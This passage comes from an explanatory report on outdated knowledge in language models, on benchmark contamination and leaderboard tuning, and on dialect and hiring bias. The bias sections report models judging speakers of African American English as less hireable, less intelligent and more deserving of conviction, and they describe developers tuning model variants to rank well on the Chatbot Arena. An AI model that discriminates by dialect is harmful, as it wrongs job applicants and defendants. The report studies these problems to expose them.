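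A larger model did not solve the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues trained an outdated model that was 60% larger. It made better predictions overall, but its disadvantage grew just as fast as the smaller outdated model's, and by late 2019 the smaller up-to-date model was beating it. Both sizes were tiny by later standards, and two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. But a 2023 comparison of models with up to 540 billion parameters also found that larger models were not reliably better on fast-changing facts.

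The outdated model had the most trouble with names, numbers and new words such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. Its perplexity was about 110 on words that had recently become common, compared with 22 on all words. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. It fell to 76 the second time if the first occurrence was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word.

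Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, and accuracy was lower for models whose training data ended earlier. On questions that came with a news article containing the answer, a model a year out of date did as well as a current one, because it could copy the answer.

### Tasks that age at different speeds

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues studied models trained for a specific task, such as sorting tweets. For each of eight tasks, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labeled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. They scored most tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

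The worst case was classifying US politicians' tweets as Republican or Democratic. A classifier trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the same as random guessing. The 2020 tweets were harder to classify, since even a classifier trained on tweets from that year scored only 78.0 on them. Outdated training data therefore accounted for about 30 of the 43 points lost. Some of those 30 points may have been due to label shift, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

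At the other extreme, predictions of a restaurant review's star rating got only about one point worse in five years. Performance could also decline at different rates on tasks that used the same kind of text. In tweets, classifying names as people, places or organisations became about one point less accurate for each period of separation, while predicting party affiliation became almost eight points less accurate.

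Luu and colleagues also tried training the model on recent unlabeled text before training it on the old labeled examples. Using 2020 tweets raised the party classifier's score only from 48.4 to 50.8. In a task on scientific papers, the extra scientific text helped much more, but its age hardly mattered. Papers from 1980 to 1999 raised the score on recent papers from 57.2 to 66.4, and papers from 2010 to 2016 raised it to 66.8. For a task like the party classifier's, developers need newly labeled examples.

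### Training with dates attached

Dhingra and colleagues tried to supply the missing dates. They continued training T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018, with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. They gave a comparison model the same articles without the labels. Both models then had to complete sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", whose correct ending depends on the year. The F1 score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the right one.

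For the years in their training data, the dated model scored 29.6 and the undated one 28.1. For 2019 and 2020, which were not in either model's training data, the dated model scored 22.2 and the undated one 19.8. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the dated model answered Jerome Powell, who had taken over in 2018, and the undated one answered Janet Yellen, his predecessor. Neither model predicted any fact that changed after 2018. The dates only made it easier to carry the latest known answer forward. For facts that had changed before, they also made the model's confidence fall faster as the year in the question moved into the future.

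Training language models to take account of dates remains mostly a research idea. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) still lists adding dates to documents as something to try. *TiMoE* (2025) combines model parts trained on text from different periods and switches off those trained on text from after the question's date. Its best versions were about 3% more accurate on time-sensitive questions than other models of similar size.

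### Why the effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one

Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff, but a model's knowledge of a particular source may match an earlier date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call this date the effective cutoff. They give the example of someone who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

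"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" (2024) measured effective cutoffs using 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles. It collected the version of each article that was online every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then calculated a model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity tends to be lowest on text that closely matches the training data, so the paper took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

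For Pythia, a family of open models, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the developers' copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, another open model, it was mid-2019, although the training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

The main cause was old copies in web crawls, which are collections of pages downloaded by programs. A crawl from 2023 contains many earlier versions of Wikipedia articles, often on other websites. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020 because copies remained on other sites.

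Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss many. Two versions of an article that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers may both stay in the training data. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge more outdated. Pythia's developers had deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because the older copies from the web had more influence.

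The lowest point is often a broad dip, so the method gives only a rough date. The result also holds only for the source tested. For *New York Times* articles, which are rarely revised, effective cutoffs matched the end of the web data. But the causes persist. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain that FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, removes duplicates only within each crawl, because removing them across all crawls left lower-quality text. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used had not appeared in an earlier crawl.

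### Tuning a model towards a target year

A model that answers with old facts may also contain newer ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019. Its F1 score was 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022.

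Adding "as of year 2022" to each question, with five worked examples, raised the score to 27.4. Further training on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though the questions didn't mention the year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and those most like the training questions improved no more than the rest, so the model hadn't just learned the test answers. Training on answers from random years did not have the same effect. The further training seems to have changed which of its stored facts the model used.

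Tuning can't supply facts that the model never learned. It also had limits for years before the cutoff. LLaMA2 did better when tuned to and tested on 2019 than when tuned to and tested on 2022. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained too little text about the most recent facts. Today chatbots commonly receive the current date along with the user's question, but newer models can still give an outdated fact even when they have learned the recent one.

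### Continued training and forgetting

The obvious way to add new facts to a model is to continue training it on new text. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When Lazaridou and colleagues continually updated their model on new documents, its perplexity on words that had recently become common fell from 110 to 66, but its predictions for older text got worse.

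*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) divides updating a model's knowledge into three tasks: keeping facts that stay true, such as where Ronaldo played in 2010, replacing outdated facts, and adding new ones. *Carpe Diem* (2023) found that the usual methods had trouble with all three. They lost old knowledge that was still true and failed to drop outdated facts or take in the updated ones.

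The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old text with the new. Dhingra and colleagues updated their dated model on half 2019 news and half older news. After 10,000 steps, it matched a dated model retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

Li and colleagues tested replay over a much longer period, using 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024. They continued training a model on each crawl in turn, taking half of the text from the new crawl and half from all the earlier ones. The model nearly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation. Without replay, perplexity on older months was about 8.5% higher than for a model trained on all the months together.

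The best amount of old text to replay depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics, which changes slowly, but hurt with PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because it brought back web pages from before the library existed.

More recent results are encouraging, at least for small models. Öncel and colleagues updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only web crawls from after each model's cutoff. Five of the six got better at answering questions about news from after the cutoff, and five got better at questions about news from before it. Average scores on 13 general benchmarks barely changed. They credit the old pages that reappear in every new crawl, which act as replay. This repetition, which also gives a model an early effective cutoff, may therefore protect it from forgetting.

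These averages hide losses on individual questions. For the model that gained most, the update corrected 25.3% of its answers to true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff but turned 13.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 12.2 points. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since guessing is right half the time on such questions. Forgetting remains an active research problem. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls it the main risk of continued training, and *When to Review* (2026) proposes bringing back each old example on its own schedule, sooner for examples that are harder for the model.

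### Editing single facts

Retraining a model on billions of words seems wasteful if only a few facts have changed. Knowledge editing instead changes some of the model's weights so that a particular question gets a new answer. The 2023 review *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* treats repeated editing as an alternative to continued training.

Editing requires someone to notice each change and supply the correction, whereas continued training can use new text as it arrives. Dhingra and colleagues point out, however, that a model updated from plain text must separate the facts that have changed from those that haven't. A single change can also affect many answers. If a country gets a new prime minister, answers about the predecessor's job and the prime minister's age and party may need correcting too. Editing is still mostly a research technique, better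 suited to a few corrections than to keeping a whole model current.

### Retrieving documents when someone asks a question

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the model can copy the answer from them, as Lazaridou and colleagues' outdated model did with news articles.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested this with FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions of four types. They ran the models on 500 of the questions, 125 of each type, on 26 April 2023. Under the strict marking in the table, any false or outdated claim made the whole answer wrong.

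| Type of question | Example | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | Which breed of dog did Elizabeth II famously keep? | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Changes over several years | How many models of car does Tesla sell? | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Changes within about a year | What is Brad Pitt's latest film? | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He was not allowed to play.) | 33.9% | 71.0% |
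| All questions | | 28.6% | 75.6% |

GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, and giving it the current date did not make up for this. Its scores were low partly because it declined to answer 60% of the questions whose answers change quickly. Under looser marking, which considered only the main answer, it got 46.4% of all the questions right.

Taking the answer straight from Google's results page scored 39.6%, so the model also added a lot by comparing sources. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen. Listing the results from oldest to newest worked slightly better than listing them in random order.

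Search is now a common feature of chatbots, but even with search results, GPT-4 got four in ten of the questions with fast-changing answers wrong. An outdated model may also fail to recognise that a document is relevant. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about the 2020 hurricane season. A model can connect it to a passage about damage from "Iota" only if it knows that Iota was a hurricane.

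The answers also depend on how current the search tool is. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) limited the dates an agent could search while it completed the abstracts of scientific papers, and its performance varied with those dates. Choosing a different model or telling the model to reason step by step reduced the effect. Search results also go out of date, which causes errors when an agent ignores how long ago it retrieved them.

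## Leaked test questions and tuned leaderboard entries, 2023 to 2025

The web text used to train language models contains many benchmark questions and their answers. By 2023 developers were finding this contamination in their own training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites reports from OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, was contaminated in GPT-4's training data. Meta reported that more than 10% of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was highly contaminated in Llama 2's.

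### How test questions reach the training data

Test questions leak most simply by direct copying, when someone posts a benchmark online and developers' programs download the page along with everything else. Copies can also get into the smaller, more carefully chosen data used for post-training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model with published training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one stage of post-training. Olmo 3's developers, who had reported a score on ZebraLogic, have since fixed the error.

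Training on paraphrased test questions can inflate scores almost as much as training on the originals. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one question, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", which became "produce 16 eggs each day". After a version of Llama 2 was trained on the reworded questions, its accuracy on the original ones rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised the score on that benchmark, from 54.8% to at least 80.9%.

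The gain is smaller when the leaked questions are mixed with other material. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared copies of one small model. A copy trained on six whole benchmarks, repeated three times among 10,000 clean examples, scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than a copy trained on 15,000 clean examples. A third copy, trained only on 1.2 million clean examples, gained 18.7 points, so a large gain alone is not evidence of contamination.

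Developers who remove every copy of a question may still leave other text that points to its answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, online discussions and examples generated by other models. Generated examples have become more important as developers train on synthetic data, meaning text written by a language model. If that model learned the test, it may write new versions of the questions without being asked. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model.

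Some overlap between training data and test questions is probably a coincidence, because many people set the same exercises. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, includes the standard exercise of flattening a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a given test problem, whatever their wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data, and found at least one such example for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a benchmark from Codeforces, a programming contest website.

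### How researchers look for leaks

Developers usually search their training data for long sequences that also occur in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted any shared run of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4 any shared run of 50 characters. The method is fast, but it misses reworded questions, such as the one about Janet's ducks. It also raises false alarms, for example when two different questions offer the same list of answers. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the matching pairs they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs. All of them together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

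A better method uses embeddings to find the training examples closest in meaning to each question, then asks a language model whether any of them is the same problem. This catches many paraphrases, but the model makes mistakes, and there are too many pairs to check them all. Like the search for shared words, this method requires the training data, which most companies keep secret.

Outsiders can look for traces of leaked tests in a model's answers instead. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, contain a unique string of random characters and a request that developers exclude any document with that string from training. The string is too long to guess, so a model that can recite it without looking it up must have seen it in training. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string,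 as some earlier models could.

This proves that Gemini 3's training data included text with the marker, but not that it included BIG-bench's questions, because the marker also appears in blog posts about testing and other benchmarks have copied it. Google chose to filter out text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the marker is there. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues under the post that this method is stricter, since it also catches copies from which someone has removed the marker. The post's author replies that it leaves in material that is hard to identify without the marker. Both would prefer to use the two filters together. A model that can't recite the marker may still have learned the questions from unmarked copies.

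Another check is to give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues note that an exact completion does not prove the model was trained on the question, and that the check would miss a model trained on paraphrases.

Researchers can also compare scores on questions published before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older Codeforces problems and none out of ten recent ones. If the model had been equally good at both kinds, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems was about 1 in 185,000. However, the newer problems might have been harder, and a date comparison can't rule that out. The method also doesn't work for a benchmark whose questions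 all came out at once.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin of GSM8K

A twin test controls for difficulty by copying everything about a benchmark except its questions, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K, on which the best models were by then scoring over 95%. The team worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs tests.

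The team hired people in the United States to write the problems and banned them from using chatbots. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and other checks. Language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

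Three checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

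Zhang and colleagues then tested about 60 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

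Chance could produce a gap of two to four points on tests of this size. The largest drops were well above that range and were concentrated in certain model families. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi series did worse on the new test, as did most models from the French company Mistral. The exact gaps depended on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from 0.5 to 3.5, but the overall pattern across families stayed similar.

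To test whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to the text of the old test questions, using a measure closely related to perplexity. A model trained on the questions should give them a higher probability. Models that gave higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings).

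Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score but gave the old questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that marks each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this leaked the right reasoning but not the questions. The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability, and their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Other developers may have collected training problems that resembled GSM8K's, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

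The strongest models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of dropping, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems.

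A twin test can miss a kind of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues demonstrated later. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on those questions and on the other half. The model had learned how to do MuSR puzzles in general, so it would have done equally well on a newly written twin. Its accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that it hadn't become better at reasoning. This is weak evidence, though, because Olmo 3 scored little better than guessing on those puzzles throughout.

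In a more realistic version of the experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were reworded MuSR questions, about the rate at which the team had found matches for other benchmarks. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. The team found no MuSR-like problems in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the experiment shows how much such a leak could raise a score, not that one raised Olmo 3's.

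### Chatbot Arena's ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to leak. A visitor types in any question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before learning the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site had collected more than 240,000 votes by the time Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and companies regularly cited its leaderboard when they launched a model.

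A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A's strength is 4, B's is 2 and C's is 1, A should beat B two times out of three, and B should beat C equally often. A should beat C four times out of five, even if the two have never been compared directly. The leaderboard shows strengths on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

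### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta's head of generative AI credited "an experimental chat version" with an Arena rating of 1417, but Meta had released a different version to the public. After complaints, LMArena, which by then ran the Arena site, published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, and often included emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

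In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said it often experiments with different versions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

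### Private variants and unequal data

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's own rules gave large companies an unfair advantage. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reported that companies could enter several private versions of a model under false names and then publish the rating of only the one they released. Meta tested 27 such versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while university laboratories tested none.

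Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, as with the coin-tossers. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Small differences can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

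Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received much more data than others. A company that runs its own model sees every question the Arena sends it, and each extra variant brings in more. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. The questions help companies prepare because some recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

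To estimate the value of Arena data, the team trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions with a language model as judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none (65.9% against 66.5%), so the gain seems to have been specific to Arena-style questions.

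LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of this. It says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It correctly points out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in the Arena.

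The two sides disagree most about the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, saying in one place that 10 variants add about 100 points and in another that 20 variants add about 50. LMArena replies that such figures depend entirely on the assumed differences between variants. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

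That estimate is plausible. Ignoring ties, the standard error of a rating is about 10 points after 1,200 votes between evenly matched models and about 6 after 3,000. The best of 50 equally strong variants would gain about 14 points from luck after 3,000 votes each. New votes after the release would gradually remove that gain, and another 3,000 would roughly halve it.

LMArena is right that luck alone can't lift a model far for long. Its answer is less convincing when the variants really differ, because new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the version voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. The risk, as with the customised Llama 4, is that a company may find the version best suited to the Arena's voters and then release a different one. Willison objected that the policy encourages companies to game the ranking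 and hides the scores of the rejected versions.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to about three private variants at a time. LMArena agreed to a smaller change. If a company has tested more than 10 variants at once, the leaderboard will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes.

### Private tests and renewed tests

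Keeping a test secret prevents leaks through the web, but testing a commercial model still requires sending the questions to the company's computers, and the company could store them. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but they held back a few problems in case GSM1k leaked.

A secret test also requires the public to trust whoever runs it. Outsiders can't look for wrong answers in the key or check whether the questions measure what the tester advertises. Truong and colleagues warn that companies that run private tests often sell access or advice as well, and might favour their clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the design, including what the test measures, how the scoring works and the evidence that the scores are valid. The owner of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, for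 example, keeps the questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades.

This would let outsiders judge the method, though they would still have to trust each score. As a partial solution, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Outsiders could then check the questions, but by that point the test would be of little use.

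The alternative is to replace the questions regularly, which can be expensive. GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final test. Harder tests cost far more. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, imagines a test of 1,000 programming tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to create. At $250 an hour, the test would cost $15 million, and replacing a third of the tasks every year would cost another $5 million a year. Heiner's company, Surge, sells this kind of work, but the arithmetic explains why many benchmark builders reuse public material or settle for small tests.

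New questions also make it harder to compare scores from different years, because a small change in how people choose them can shift the results, as it did with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Testers therefore need to run some older models on each new version of the test. The Arena gets new questions every day, but this doesn't prevent tuning, because a company that has learned what voters like can apply that knowledge to questions its model has never seen.

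## Bias in language models and hiring software, 2024 to 2026

Developers can tune a model for a bias test just as they can tune one for a leaderboard. The best-known test is to swap the name on a CV and see whether the result changes. A model that passes it may still treat people differently because of how they write, when they graduated or whether they mention a disability. Since 2024 researchers have measured several of these differences, but their results on hiring often conflict.

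### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They used African American English, which has its own grammar, so that "they be feelin too real" corresponds to "they feel too real" in standard American English. The team put 2,019 tweets in the dialect, and a standard English translation of each, into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words.

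For a word x, the comparison is

association(x) = average of log[P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)].

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the logarithm of their ratio is about 0.41. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect. The team also tested unpaired tweets, because real applicants write about different things, and got similar results.

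"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on African American English and standard English. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case on one tweet, but the job results are closer to real use, since some employers already screen applicants' social media posts with AI.

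Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text containing random errors, and found that a general bias against text that isn't standard English didn't explain the full effect.

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 chose only positive words, such as "brilliant", but it linked the dialect only with negative ones, such as "lazy". To see the effect of post-training, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the words chosen for African Americans rose from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. The average for words linked with the dialect stayed at about −1.1.

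Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and remove it, while usual post-training data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The dialect is also rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove much of it. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English.

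### Dialect bias in newer models

Newer models still have this bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short texts written in both dialects. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the texts and their writers. All 19 rated writers as less hireable when they used African American English. The share of "yes" answers fell by an average of 30.5 percentage points for hireability and 77.4 points for "professional tone".

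Sixteen of the 19 models also rated the dialect's speakers as less intelligent. Someone could defend the second result because many employers expect standard English in an application, but that reason doesn't justify the intelligence ratings.

The hiring bias reversed when Törnberg tested names instead of dialect. He put names common among different ethnic groups into otherwise identical short biographies, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points. But 18 of the 19 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit, hiring by name, and left the rest. This is a guess, since he did not compare the models before and after post-training, but it fits what Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

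Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models showed more dialect bias when they rated both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than a test of single texts would suggest.

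Telling the model which dialect it was reading often worsened the bias in these comparisons. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the same for German dialects, including in GPT-5 Mini. By contrast, when Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, the models responded with praise. Post-training seems to have taught models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

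Attempts to remove dialect bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were inconsistent when it compared them side by side. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, had more success by adding a step in which a model criticises the first answer and another to revise it. Without these steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of 15 dialect sentences and 8 of 15 standard ones. The added steps reduced bias in all three models tested, but the study used only 15 pairs of sentences, and another language model scored the bias.

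The newest models in these tests came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Why hiring tests disagree

The largest of the recent hiring tests found an advantage for women and Black candidates. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. They generated CVs from US labour statistics and made eight versions of each, one for each combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. The CVs stated these traits explicitly. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two different candidates for a job.

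Because the candidates in a pair also differed in education, experience and skills, the team could estimate how much weight a model gave to each. In post-trained models, the estimated weight for being a woman was 0.119 on a logarithmic scale. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the odds of choosing the woman are e^0.119, or about 1.13 to 1, so the model chooses her about 53 times in 100. An extra year of education gives about the same advantage. Black candidates had a smaller advantage, with odds of about 1.08 to 1, while disabled candidates had a disadvantage, with odds of about 0.94 to 1.

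In field experiments with fictitious applicants, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than applicants without a disability. Women received 4% more positive responses than men. The models, by contrast, favored Black applicants over white applicants, and they still penalized disabled applicants, but much less than human employers did.

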